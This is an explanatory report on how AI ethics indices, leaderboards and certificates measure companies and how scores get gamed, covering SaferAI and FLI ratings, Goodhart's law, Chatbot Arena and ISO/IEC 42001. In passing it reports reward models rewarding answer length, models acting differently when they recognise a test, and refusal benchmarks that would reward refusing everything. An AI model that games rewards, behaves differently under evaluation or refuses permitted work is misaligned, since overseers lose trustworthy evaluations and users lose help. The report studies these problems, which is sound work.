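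Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weights for only 6%. Agreeing on the weights would have changed little, even though they are the most visibly arbitrary part of an index. The shares may differ for ratings of AI companies, but they suggest that a rater who publishes the weights without the evidence and grades for each indicator leaves out what readers most need to explain a disagreement.

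Berg and colleagues also found a rater effect, in which an agency's overall view of a company influenced the grades it gave the company in specific categories. A rater who admires a company may read an ambiguous policy generously. The category scores then partly reflect the same opinion, even though they look like separate evidence.

Ratings that disagree can still contain information, as Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) found with ESG scores, especially about the scores' relationship with stock returns. They opposed standardising the ratings because this would lock in an imperfect measure and discourage research into better ones. Berg (2025), in a later article also called *Aggregate Confusion*, expects the disagreement to persist because ESG ratings, unlike credit ratings, have no single measurable outcome. Ratings of AI ethics have the same difficulty, because no single event could show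 that a general rating of responsibility was too high, as a borrower's default can for a credit rating.

### The same AI companies in different indices

SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, scored 12 companies' safety frameworks, which are their published policies for identifying and limiting catastrophic risks from their models. The scoring, described in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Five of the 12 companies also appear in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index.

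| Company | SaferAI, overall | Future of Life Institute, total | Future of Life Institute, safety frameworks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 2.66 (C+) | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | 2.28 (C) | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | 1.32 (D+) | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 2.01 (C) | C |
| xAI | 16% | 0.65 (F) | D |

The two overall rankings differ only in the order of Meta and Google DeepMind. Their rank correlation is 0.9, and two random orders of five companies would match at least this closely only about 4% of the time. This is some evidence that the rankings measure the same thing, though it comes from only five companies.

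Google DeepMind's scores from two assessors are not comparable. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence gave the company 75% for its response to the government on AI safety policies, and SaferAI later gave it 20%. SaferAI chose an aspirational standard, under which a company that adopted the best practice of any competitor on every criterion would still reach only 51%. Because the assessors measured different things, the drop from 75% to 20% does not show whether the company became less safe.

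Differences in scope also explain much of the disagreement over Meta. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta and Google DeepMind almost equally, but they report that another rater, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. They attribute the difference to their scoring only the commitments in the companies' frameworks, while other raters also count safety research and the documents that companies publish with new models. Meta's framework described its risk modelling and monitoring more explicitly, while Google DeepMind's relied more on discretionary phrases.

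However, scope cannot be the whole explanation. The Future of Life Institute's safety frameworks domain uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on its evidence, but the institute's own experts do the grading. They too placed Google DeepMind above Meta. They may have judged or weighted the same passages differently, and both companies had revised their frameworks by then. In any case, SaferAI's one-point difference is too small to support a ranking, since its researchers concede that reasonable evaluators could disagree about individual grades.

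Scores in the Future of Life Institute's index may reflect a rater effect. Anthropic had the best score in every domain in the December 2025 edition and in five of six domains in July 2026, whereas in SaferAI's assessment Anthropic led in two dimensions and OpenAI in the other two. Anthropic may instead be better across the institute's wider range of topics. Outsiders can't test for a rater effect without the experts' confidential grades.

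SaferAI's scores record whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good. A company could earn credit for defining a danger threshold that is too high to identify a dangerous model. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%. The institute's index can't be used to check that score because it doesn't include G42.

### What the AI Safety Index may be measuring instead

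Mistral, which came last in the July 2026 index, objected in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the index penalises open-source efforts. The company publishes its models' weights so that customers can add their own safety controls. Its objection implies that the index partly measures a business model. This is partly persuasive for the indicator on protecting safeguards from fine-tuning (further training by users), because safeguards are much harder to protect once the weights are public. It doesn't explain Mistral's failing grade for governance, where the indicators cover company structure and whistleblowing. Z.ai also publishes model weights, and its total score was more than twice Mistral's.

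National custom can also affect the scores. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) gave Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and DeepSeek failing grades, but cautioned that it scored companies on norms, such as self-governance and information-sharing, that are far less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. China also already regulated advanced AI, so companies there had less reason to write their own rules. For the 2026 edition, the institute gave its experts an explanation of Chinese regulation to reduce this bias.

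The institute also acknowledges that its reliance on public information and unverified company reports rules out some topics, such as how much a company invests in protecting its model weights. It describes its benchmark results as a floor for current harm, since benchmarks miss harms such as AI's effects on education and self-harm linked to chatbots.

The Future of Life Institute also acknowledges that its index may undervalue safety culture because it focuses on practices that can be observed and documented. The index has an indicator for whether employees feel safe to report concerns, but the evidence comes from leaders' behaviour, outside sources and past incidents. The institute considered Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but found that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. If Meta had silenced the same criticism without public attention, an assessor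 would have seen only the policy.

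## How a score distorts the conduct it measures

Once a score affects a company's sales or reputation, the company has a reason to raise it, and raising it can be cheaper than improving what it measures. The British economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in a 1975 paper on monetary policy, writing that any pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The American social scientist Donald Campbell went further, arguing that the more people rely on a social indicator for decisions, the more they corrupt it and the more it distorts the process it should monitor. The wording that most people now quote as Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...", comes from a 1997 article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities.

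Campbell's version is more worrying for the council. If only Goodhart is right, the council can no longer learn much about how fair the hiring tool is from its fairness score. If Campbell is right too, the tool itself may become less fair, because the vendor has moved staff from improving the tool to improving the score.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The regressional and extremal mechanisms can arise when a buyer simply picks the highest score, even if nobody changes their conduct.

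### Choosing the highest score

Regressional Goodhart occurs because every imperfect score contains some luck, and a buyer who selects for high scores also selects for luck. Let V be a firm's true quality and N the noise in its score, such as grading errors or a policy that happened to be easy to find. The score is

S = V + N

Suppose that V and N are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. A firm scores 3. Quality and noise have the same distribution and enter the score in the same way, so the buyer has no reason to credit either with more than half of it:

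E[V | S] = S/2

The firm's expected quality is therefore 1.5. It is still very likely a good choice, with about a 98% chance of being above average, but it has only about a 2% chance of being as good as its score.

More generally, the expected quality is the score multiplied by Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(N)). With a noise variance of 0.25, a score of 3 gives an expected quality of 2.4. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, describes regressional Goodhart as apparently the easiest form to beat, since a buyer who knows how noisy the scores are can shrink them towards the average. Shrinking the scores can change how the firms rank. A firm that scores 2.5 on good evidence, with a noise variance of 0.25, has an expected quality of 2.0 and is a better choice than the firm with the noisier score of 3.

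The correction works because large errors are rare under a normal distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) considers noise that follows a power law with a thicker tail than that of quality, so that huge errors are more common than huge differences in quality. In that case, the correlation between score and quality turns negative among the top scores. An automatic grader that gave enormous marks to any document containing certain phrases could produce such errors, and a buyer who then chose the top scorer would do worse than one who chose a slightly lower scorer.

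In extremal Goodhart, the indicator tracks the goal in the ordinary range but not beyond it. Suppose recruiters overrule most hiring tools in 2% to 10% of cases, and that within this range a higher rate means they pay more attention. A council that picks the tool with the highest rate might get one that recruiters overrule 60% of the time because its ratings are useless. The refusal benchmarks have the same weakness, since a model that refused every request would get a perfect score. An assessor can guard against this by capping the indicator or pairing it with a test that penalises the extreme, but must first suspect where the indicator stops tracking the goal, because data from ordinary products won't show it.

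### Acting on the indicator

In causal Goodhart, the assessor or regulator intervenes on the indicator and breaks its link with the goal. Suppose vendors who test their tools carefully also write long manuals, so the council requires every bidder to submit a manual of at least 40 pages. Every bidder complies, but none of the tools becomes fairer, and manual length no longer helps the council tell careful vendors from careless ones.

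*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example from language model training. A reward model is a program that grades answers during training. If informative answers tend to be long, the reward model may learn to reward length, and the language model being trained then writes longer answers that are no better.

The obvious remedy is to change the indicator, for instance from the length of the manual to the results of a specified test. Scores from before and after the change are then no longer comparable, a drawback that Wan and colleagues accepted when they revised the transparency index's indicators in 2025. Those being scored will also be under pressure to game the new indicator.

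Manheim and Garrabrant call it adversarial Goodhart when someone with different goals exploits the measure. A vendor that padded its manual on its own initiative would be an example. Vendors may also exploit the definitions behind a score. In *Decisional value scores*, Waters, Mapp and Honenberger (2024) propose to score a system by the share of its decisions that meet an ethical standard, and concede that the rule for counting decisions may be partly a matter of stipulation. If a hiring tool makes 100 shortlisting decisions and 20 are unfair, it scores 80%. If the vendor also counts 400 harmless decisions, such as when to send each applicant a receipt, the score rises to 96%. Waters and colleagues warn that comparisons between systems are unlikely to mean much without a common counting rule.

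An incentive can create the problem it is meant to reduce. Manheim and Garrabrant recall the story, possibly a legend, that British authorities in India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. A rater who gave points for every bias problem a vendor found and corrected would likewise reward careless first versions.

An assessor can make gaming harder by keeping the test questions secret. Vendors then can't prepare for particular questions, but neither they nor anyone else can dispute a bad one. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin had to read the ETHICS questions to show that many had little to do with ethics. Keeping questions secret from the developer also doesn't prevent the model from behaving differently when it recognises a test. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found that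 awareness of being evaluated made models less likely to break rules covertly.

### Rewarding one task out of two

Even an honest company may neglect what a score leaves out. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why, using a model of an employer and a worker with several tasks. One of its examples is the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test results. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

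The same reasoning applies to a company whose small ethics team can write policies or change the company's practice. An assessor can read the policies but cannot observe the practice. The team puts effort t₁ into policies and t₂ into practice. The company earns a reward α, in sales or reputation, for each unit of t₁.

Suppose first that the two kinds of work are perfect substitutes, so that the cost depends only on total effort, t₁ + t₂. Moving an hour from practice to policies then leaves the cost unchanged and earns the company α. As long as α is above zero, the company gains by moving every hour, and t₂ falls to zero.

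If α is zero, the company gains nothing from either task. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will still do some work, because work is pleasant up to a point. They also assume that people are then willing to divide their time as the employer prefers. If the policies are worthless without some change in practice, it is better to reward neither task than to reward policies alone. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why so many jobs pay a fixed wage even when the employer could measure part of the work.

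When the two tasks compete less completely, some reward for policies may still be right. If the company doesn't mind risk and practice remains unobservable, the best reward is

α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ is the value of one more unit of policy work, and B₂ is the value of one more unit of practical work. C₁₂ is how much an extra unit of policy work raises the cost of additional practical work, and C₂₂ is how much an extra unit of practical work raises that same cost. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of practical work the company drops for each extra unit of policy work.

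For example, suppose a unit of policy work is worth 2 (B₁) and a unit of practical work is worth 5 (B₂). If each unit of policy work displaces 0.3 units of practical work, the best reward for policy work is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 per unit. If it displaces 0.4 units, the best reward is zero. Above 0.4 the best reward is negative, so the assessor should discourage policy writing even though policies are valuable in themselves.

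C₁₂ can also be negative. A company that writes a policy on releases has to decide who may stop one, and this can make it easier to stop a release in practice. Policy work and practical work are then complements, and the assessor should reward policies more than they are worth on their own. Whether a score for policies does harm depends on how a company produces them. Answering raters' questionnaires leaves a team less time for the product, but a company that has never written down its rules may learn something by doing so.

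The case for removing the reward is also weaker for companies than for teachers. It assumes someone who will do a reasonable amount of work without a reward and divide it as the employer wishes. If a score is removed, a company under competitive pressure may do neither task.

Displacement is smaller when the measured task is close to the goal. The transparency index is meant to encourage disclosure, and when companies were asked to report for it in 2024, they disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. But the effect has limits. In 2025, all five scored members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but see little benefit in a high one.

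An assessor can also observe some of the practical work by visiting a few of the vendor's clients, chosen at random, and watching how recruiters use the tool. Since the vendor can't know which clients the assessor will visit, it has a reason to improve practice at all of them. But each vendor's score then depends on a different handful of clients, so part of any difference between two vendors' scores is luck, and the S/2 problem returns. The assessor can reduce the role of luck by visiting more clients, but this costs more.

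### Law schools and heart surgeons

The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied how American law schools responded to the rankings in *U.S. News & World Report*. Their book *Engines of Anxiety* (2016) draws on more than 200 interviews with students, deans and other administrators. Schools shifted scholarship money towards applicants with high test scores, which the ranking counted. Some moved applicants with lower scores into part-time programmes, because the ranking did not count part-time students' scores at the time. Some gave their own unemployed graduates temporary jobs when the employment figures were due. The interviews are good evidence that schools did these things and why, but they can't show how much worse legal education became as a result.

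Research on heart surgery comes closer to measuring the harm. New York began publishing hospitals' death rates after coronary bypass operations in December 1990, and Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared trends in these two states with trends elsewhere, using records of elderly patients from 1987 to 1994. It measured how ill patients were mainly by hospital spending on them in the previous year.

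Among bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania, that spending fell from $4,850 in 1990 to $4,511 in 1994, while in the other states it stayed at about $3,660. After controlling for other differences between hospitals, Dranove and colleagues estimate that the report cards reduced the severity of bypass patients' illness by 3.7% to 5.3%. They found no such fall among heart attack patients, whom hospitals can't select because they have to admit them as emergencies. Surgeons also operated on more heart attack patients than before, but the whole increase came from patients who had not been in hospital in the year before their heart attack. In a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said they had accepted only healthier candidates because of the report cards.

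Adjusting for illness did not prevent this selection. A surgeon who examines a patient knows more about the risks than any database records, and a few unlucky deaths can damage a surgeon's reputation more than a few lucky survivals improve it.

The report cards had benefits too. Sicker patients became more likely to be treated at teaching hospitals, and Dranove and colleagues take teaching status as a rough sign of quality. Yet they conclude that costs rose overall and health outcomes got worse, especially for sicker patients. Earlier studies had credited New York's report card with dramatic improvements, but most looked only at patients who had the operation. If surgeons turn away the sickest, the published death rate can fall while more people die for lack of surgery. The paper's negative conclusion covers only the short run and assumes that nothing else made the two states diverge.

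Keeping the results private would give surgeons less reason to avoid sick patients, but also less reason to improve. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012), a blog post that also draws on later research, concludes that patient selection and quality improvement both occur when report cards are public.

If a hiring vendor's fairness score came from real shortlists, the vendor could similarly turn away employers whose applicants make equal results hard to achieve. An assessor could detect this by looking at every employer that asked for the tool, but would need access to the vendor's sales records.

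### Private tests on an AI leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard for language models, run by LMArena. Visitors enter a prompt, receive answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model *i* a strength πᵢ and assumes that model *i* beats model *j* with probability πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ). The leaderboard measures popularity rather than ethics, but companies care about it enough that it illustrates how pressure to score well can affect a score.

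*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They found that some providers tested many versions privately and could then publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested ten between January and March 2025.

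This practice is a deliberate use of regressional Goodhart. If 27 versions are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the highest score will on average be about two standard errors above the true value. Singh and colleagues tested the role of chance by submitting the same Cohere model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. When they submitted two different versions of a larger model, the scores were 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

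LMArena disputes much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It points out that the margins of error for the identical models overlap, so the gap between their scores is ordinary statistical noise. This is correct. With margins of about 21 points either way, two identical models would differ by roughly 12 points on average. But a provider that chooses the best of several results exploits this noise, so the objection still stands.

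LMArena is more persuasive about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage, but about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena says these figures depend on a spread the researchers chose arbitrarily. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical reply, adds that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between versions, and that helping a provider find its best version is part of a benchmark's purpose. LMArena's own simulation gives a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. With the wider margins of the Cohere experiment, the best of 27 equal versions would gain about 20 points. Luck can therefore move a model past several close competitors but not lift a weak model to the top.

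The two sides also disagree about access. Singh and colleagues say that only a few preferred providers could test many versions, and they found no private models from academic laboratories. LMArena replies that its testing policy has been public since March 2024 and that any provider may submit versions if there is capacity. But it also promised to state explicitly that all providers may test several versions, which suggests the old policy was unclear.

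Private testing also gives a provider more of the visitors' prompts, which it can use for training. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model on the same amount of data, but with different shares of it from the Arena. On ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena prompts, the version with no Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons with a Llama model, and the version with 70% Arena data won 49.9%. The gain did not carry over to MMLU, a general knowledge test, where they scored 66.5% and 65.9% respectively. LMArena objects that the experiment does not show a gain with human voters, because a language model judged the ArenaHard answers.

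Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions a provider can test at once, perhaps to three. Providers could then no longer test unreleased models without making the scores public. LMArena instead plans to mark a model's score as provisional if its provider tested more than ten versions in parallel. The mark would stay until the released model had collected 2,000 new votes. New votes correct a score that was high by luck, without exposing the failed versions. They do less to correct for training on the Arena's prompts, because prompts recur. Of the prompts that Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

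## How certification works and what a certificate says

A certifier decides only whether a vendor meets a standard, so the vendor that hires it can't gain by scoring slightly higher than a competitor, as model developers could on Chatbot Arena. The vendor still has a reason to do whatever will get it certified, so a buyer needs to know what the standard covers and how the certifier checked that the vendor met it.

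### From standard to withdrawal

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes standards, some jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), but does not issue certificates. Separate organisations issue them after a conformity assessment, in which they compare evidence about a company or product with the standard's requirements.

DQS's *ISO 42001 explained*, a certifier's guide, describes a two-stage audit. In the first stage, auditors usually read the company's documents and judge whether it is ready. In the second, they interview staff and inspect records to see whether the company does what its documents say. Auditors look at only a sample, so they can miss a fault in a project they didn't pick.

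A certificate for a management system usually lasts three years. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, the certifier returns about once a year for a smaller surveillance audit. It suspends the certificate if the company seriously or persistently fails to meet the requirements, or refuses an audit. If the company doesn't fix the problem in time, the certifier withdraws the certificate or narrows its scope. A fault that arises just after one visit can go unnoticed until the next, so an unauthorised change like the one to Grok's system prompt could do all its harm between audits.

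Accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in the UK, check that certifiers are competent and impartial. According to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), UKAS was piloting accreditation for bodies that certify AI management systems. UKAS reported 12 more applicants after a first group. A vendor can buy a certificate from an unaccredited body, so the council should look up the certifier as well as the certificate.

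### System, product, process or person

The word "certified" on a vendor's website can refer to four different things.

| What the certifier examines | Example | What the council would learn |
|---|---|---|
| A management system | ISO/IEC 42001 | The vendor has working procedures for managing its AI |
| A product | IEEE CertifAIEd | A given version of the tool met stated criteria |
| A process | A certified method for bias audits | The auditor's method meets a standard |
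| A person | A professional certificate for AI auditors | The auditor has shown certain knowledge and skills |

IEEE, an international association of engineers, runs the CertifAIEd program, whose criteria for products cover transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. Because the criteria include bias, a certificate is more relevant to the vendor's claim that the tool is fair, though the council would still have to check what the assessor counted as bias. IEEE also certifies professionals under the CertifAIEd name. A vendor could mention an employee's certificate next to the product, and a hurried buyer might mistake it for a certificate of the tool.

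### What ISO/IEC 42001 covers

ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures with which an organisation governs the AI it develops or uses. The organisation must assess risks, consider how its systems affect people, audit itself and correct failures. CyberSaint's *What is ISO 42001 Certification?* counts 38 controls under nine objectives in the standard's annex. Each organisation records in a Statement of Applicability which controls apply to it, so two organisations with the same certificate may have different controls in place.

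The standard sets no limit for error rates or for differences between groups. Certifiers sell product checks separately. For example, BSI (2025), the British standards body, offers a Technical Design Assessment for products alongside its audits of management systems.

Certifiers' advertising can blur this distinction. DNV's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* presents the certificate as demonstrating a company's "commitment to safe, responsible and ethical implementation, development and use of AI". A buyer could easily read that as a judgement about the AI itself.

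A sound certificate can leave a fairness claim untested. Suppose the hiring vendor's rule on bias requires it to investigate whenever the tool shortlists women at less than 70% of the rate for men. The vendor tests version 4 on last year's applications to a retail chain and gets 72%. It records the result, and a manager approves the release. The auditor finds the rule, the test record and the manager's signature, and the certifier issues a 42001 certificate.

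Nobody has made a mistake, but the vendor chose the 70% threshold itself, and a council that wanted at least 80% would reject the same result. The vendor didn't compare older with younger applicants in this test, and people who apply to a council may differ from those who apply to a shop. The certificate is good evidence that the vendor has a procedure for dealing with bias and follows it. The claim "our tool is fair" remains untested until someone defines fairness for the council's purposes and measures it on applicants like the council's own.

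The council can still use the certificate. It can ask the vendor for the exact scope, since the certified part of the company may not include the team that builds the hiring tool. It can also ask for the Statement of Applicability and the bias test records. A vendor with a working management system should have these documents ready.

In July 2025, ISO (2025) published another standard, ISO/IEC 42006, which applies to certifiers and adds to the general requirements of ISO/IEC 17021-1. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) says that specific criteria for the competence of certifiers' staff are needed because the market is new. EVS's *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025), an announcement from the Estonian standards body, lists ethics, data quality, risk and transparency as areas where AI poses special challenges for auditors.

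Better-trained auditors should agree more often on whether a company meets 42001, which would make the certificate more reliable. But the certificate would be no more valid as a measure of the tool's fairness, because the auditors would still be examining the company's procedures.

### Self-assessment and notified bodies under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates individual AI systems. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* contrasts the law's emphasis on product safety with the standard's focus on organisational practices. A 42001 certificate therefore doesn't replace the assessment that the law requires.

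Software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Before selling it, the provider must show that it meets requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. Article 43 of the Act determines who checks:

- For most uses on the list, including hiring, the provider carries out the assessment itself.
- For biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, the provider may assess itself only if it has fully applied the relevant official European standards or specifications. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a national authority.
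- AI in a product that already needs safety approval, such as a medical device, goes through the assessment for that product, which often involves a notified body.

After a successful self-assessment, the hiring vendor signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on its product. The mark would show only that the vendor had declared its own tool compliant, though the council could easily mistake it for an outside certificate. The declaration still has legal force, and authorities can demand the documents behind it and penalise a false one. The vendor must also repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. Under 42001, by contrast, it could release a very different version 5 and keep its certificate, as long as it followed its own procedures.

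These duties do not apply yet. The Act originally set August 2026 for the listed high-risk uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Until December 2027, a council in the EU can't assume the vendor has completed even a self-assessment unless the contract requires one.

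### How many certificates are deserved

Auditors fail some sound vendors and pass some unsound ones. Suppose 1,000 vendors apply for a certificate, and an audit passes 90% of the sound ones and 20% of the unsound ones.

| | 70% of vendors are sound | 30% of vendors are sound |
|---|---|---|
| Sound vendors that pass | 630 | 270 |
| Unsound vendors that pass | 60 | 140 |
| Certificates issued | 690 | 410 |
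| Share of certificates deserved | 91% | 66% |

The auditors are equally careful in both columns. In general, if s is the share of sound vendors, p the share of them that pass and q the share of unsound vendors that pass, then

share deserved = s × p / (s × p + (1 − s) × q)

To judge how far to trust a certificate, a buyer needs to know how good the audit is and have some idea of who applies. A new market offers little evidence about the applicants. If vendors must be certified to sell to public bodies, weak vendors that would never have volunteered will apply too, and the average certificate will be less trustworthy even though the auditors work as before.

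When most vendors are unsound, a certifier gains more by failing additional unsound vendors than by passing additional sound ones. In the second column, passing every sound vendor would raise the share of deserved certificates only from 66% to 68%. Cutting the pass rate for unsound vendors from 20% to 10% would raise it to 79%.

Repeat attempts have the opposite effect. If every vendor that fails tries once more, and the second result is independent of the first, 99% of sound vendors and 36% of unsound ones pass. In the second column, only 54% of certificates would then be deserved. This assumes that vendors change nothing between attempts. In practice, vendors learn from a failed audit what to fix, and some unsound ones will become sound. A certifier could help buyers judge by publishing how many attempts each vendor needed.

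A pass doesn't show how far a product exceeded the standard, so it also gives vendors no reason to do better than the standard requires. Suppose a product standard requires recruiters to open at least 60% of the applications that a hiring tool rejects. A vendor whose customers open 58% has a strong reason to improve by two points. A vendor at 61% gains nothing from the certificate by reaching 90%, although that would help rejected applicants far more than the two-point improvement would. A vendor at 20% may decide that the certificate is out of reach and do nothing. Letter grades would give the better vendors a reason to keep improving, but they would also bring back the scoring problems that a simple pass avoids. ISO/IEC 42001 requires companies to keep improving their management systems, but it doesn't specify how much any product must improve.

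### How people read a label

In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues asked 302 people in Switzerland to rate AI systems from 0 to 100, first without and then with a certification label. The sample matched the population by age and gender. For high-stakes uses (hiring, loans and medical diagnosis), average trust rose from 49 to 58 points. Among those who chose the hiring scenario, willingness to use the system rose from 36 to 64.

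The label was the Swiss Digital Initiative's existing Digital Trust Label, which covers security, data protection, reliability and "fair user interaction". Scharowski and colleagues also interviewed 12 people about it. Eleven indicated that the security criteria covered what they had in mind, but only two indicated this for the criteria on fair user interaction. Those criteria include equal treatment of users and no price discrimination based on their data, whereas a job applicant would probably take "fair" to refer to how candidates are chosen for interviews. Some participants also worried that a label without accuracy figures could lead to blind trust.

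The same people gave both ratings, so some may have raised the second because they guessed what the researchers expected. De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) largely avoided this problem in *Beyond Black Boxes* by showing the label to only some participants. Their three experiments, with 128, 232 and 846 people, all used a fictional hiring tool called MyJob. In each experiment, the label raised trust and the intention to use the system.

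In the second experiment, one version of the label also listed the EU guidelines' seven requirements for trustworthy AI. That version raised trust in the tool's competence by 2.6 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.1 for the plain label, although participants received no test results or other evidence about the tool.

The size of the effect is less certain. In the third experiment, whose participants were chosen to resemble the UK population, the detailed label raised the same kind of trust by only about 0.8 points, from 4.27 to 5.06. Part of that gap may come from distrust of the comparison group's system, because people in that group read that it had not received a certificate.

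De Almeida and colleagues also found that a label on one system can make an unlabelled system seem less competent. People who had first seen a labelled system gave the next, unlabelled one 3.92 points for competence, while those who had seen no label gave it 4.21. A small vendor that can't afford an audit could lose buyers this way without any new evidence against its product. But when certification is voluntary, buyers can learn little from a missing label. As Scharowski and colleagues point out, the system may have failed an audit or never had one.

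Other experiments found weaker effects. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports that seals generally did not change trust in AI systems, except among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. Trust in the institution may partly explain the difference, because De Almeida and colleagues told participants in the third experiment that a specialised foundation had awarded the label after experts checked the system. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) cites further studies that found no effect, and one in which labels helped only systems that initially seemed less trustworthy.

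Higher trust is useful only if the certified systems deserve it, and ratings of imaginary products can't show whether they do. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect* is a commercial summary of an experiment in which people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. It reports that certification raised trust before people used the system, but that the system's reliability mattered most afterwards. Experience would do less to correct a misleading label in hiring, because recruiters seldom learn how good the rejected applicants were and could use a poor tool for years without noticing.

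### Which certificates the UK government considers premature

The UK government's roadmap deals mainly with the quality of the people and firms that check AI systems, and compares three ways to show that an assessor does good work. It does not cover the certification of AI products.

One option is to certify the processes that assessors use, such as a bias audit. The government considers the market too immature for this. Many of the technical standards are new and few firms have adopted them, so a certificate could suggest a consensus that doesn't exist. Assessors also combine methods differently for each client, and a certified method would be harder to update as practice improves. Certification can also be slow and expensive. In cybersecurity, certification under the Common Criteria scheme took six months to a year on average, and many firms opted out because of the expense.

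The second is to accredit the firms. The government sees promise in this too, but says the firms' services vary too much for general requirements and there are few standards to accredit them against. It suggests that accredited certification of the firms' management systems may be the most feasible step for now. A client would then know that the firm is well run, but not whether its bias audits detect bias. The council faces the same limitation with the vendor's 42001 certificate.

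The government prefers the third option, a recognised profession with certified or registered members. It thinks it is too early for a regulator and a professional standard, and wants a code of ethics and a skills framework first. BCS, the chartered institute for IT, leads this work, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*.

The objection to certifying processes also applies, at least in part, to certifying people. An examiner can test whether an auditor knows statistics and employment law, but not whether she chooses the right bias audit while experts disagree about which one is right. The objection applies even more to certifying products, because a certifier who passes or fails a hiring tool for fairness has to settle on one test and one limit. The government doesn't discuss certifying products.

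## Who certifies, who pays and who checks the certifier

A competent certifier is of little use to the council if the vendor can replace it with a more lenient one, as it usually can. The vendor chooses the certifier, pays the fee and decides whether to hire it again, while the council that relies on the certificate has no part in the contract. A certifier that fails many vendors may gain buyers' trust, but it loses customers. Accreditation bodies check that certifiers are impartial, but even an accredited certifier depends on fees from the companies it judges.

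### Why a certifier might reveal very little

Even an honest certifier can have a financial reason to disclose little. In *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, Lizzeri (1999) studied a certifier with no competitors. Each seller knows the quality of its product and cannot change it. Buyers don't know the quality but draw rational conclusions from what they see. The certifier announces its fee and disclosure rule in advance and keeps to them.

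Suppose hiring tools are worth anything from 0 to 100 to a buyer, with every value equally likely. A certifier offers a certificate to any tool that is not harmful, which here means all of them. If every vendor takes one, buyers will pay 50 for a certified tool, the average value. They will assume that a tool without a certificate is worthless, since its vendor could have got one. Even a vendor whose tool is worth 90 will pay almost 50 for the certificate, because the vendor would earn nothing without one. The certifier collects nearly 50 from every vendor without telling buyers which tools are better.

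If the certifier instead published each tool's exact value, its most profitable fee would be 25, and only vendors with tools worth more than 50 would pay it. A vendor whose tool is worth exactly 50 would keep 25 after the fee, the same as it would get without a certificate, because uncertified tools would be worth 25 on average. The certifier would earn an average of 12.5 per vendor, a quarter of what it earns by revealing nothing.

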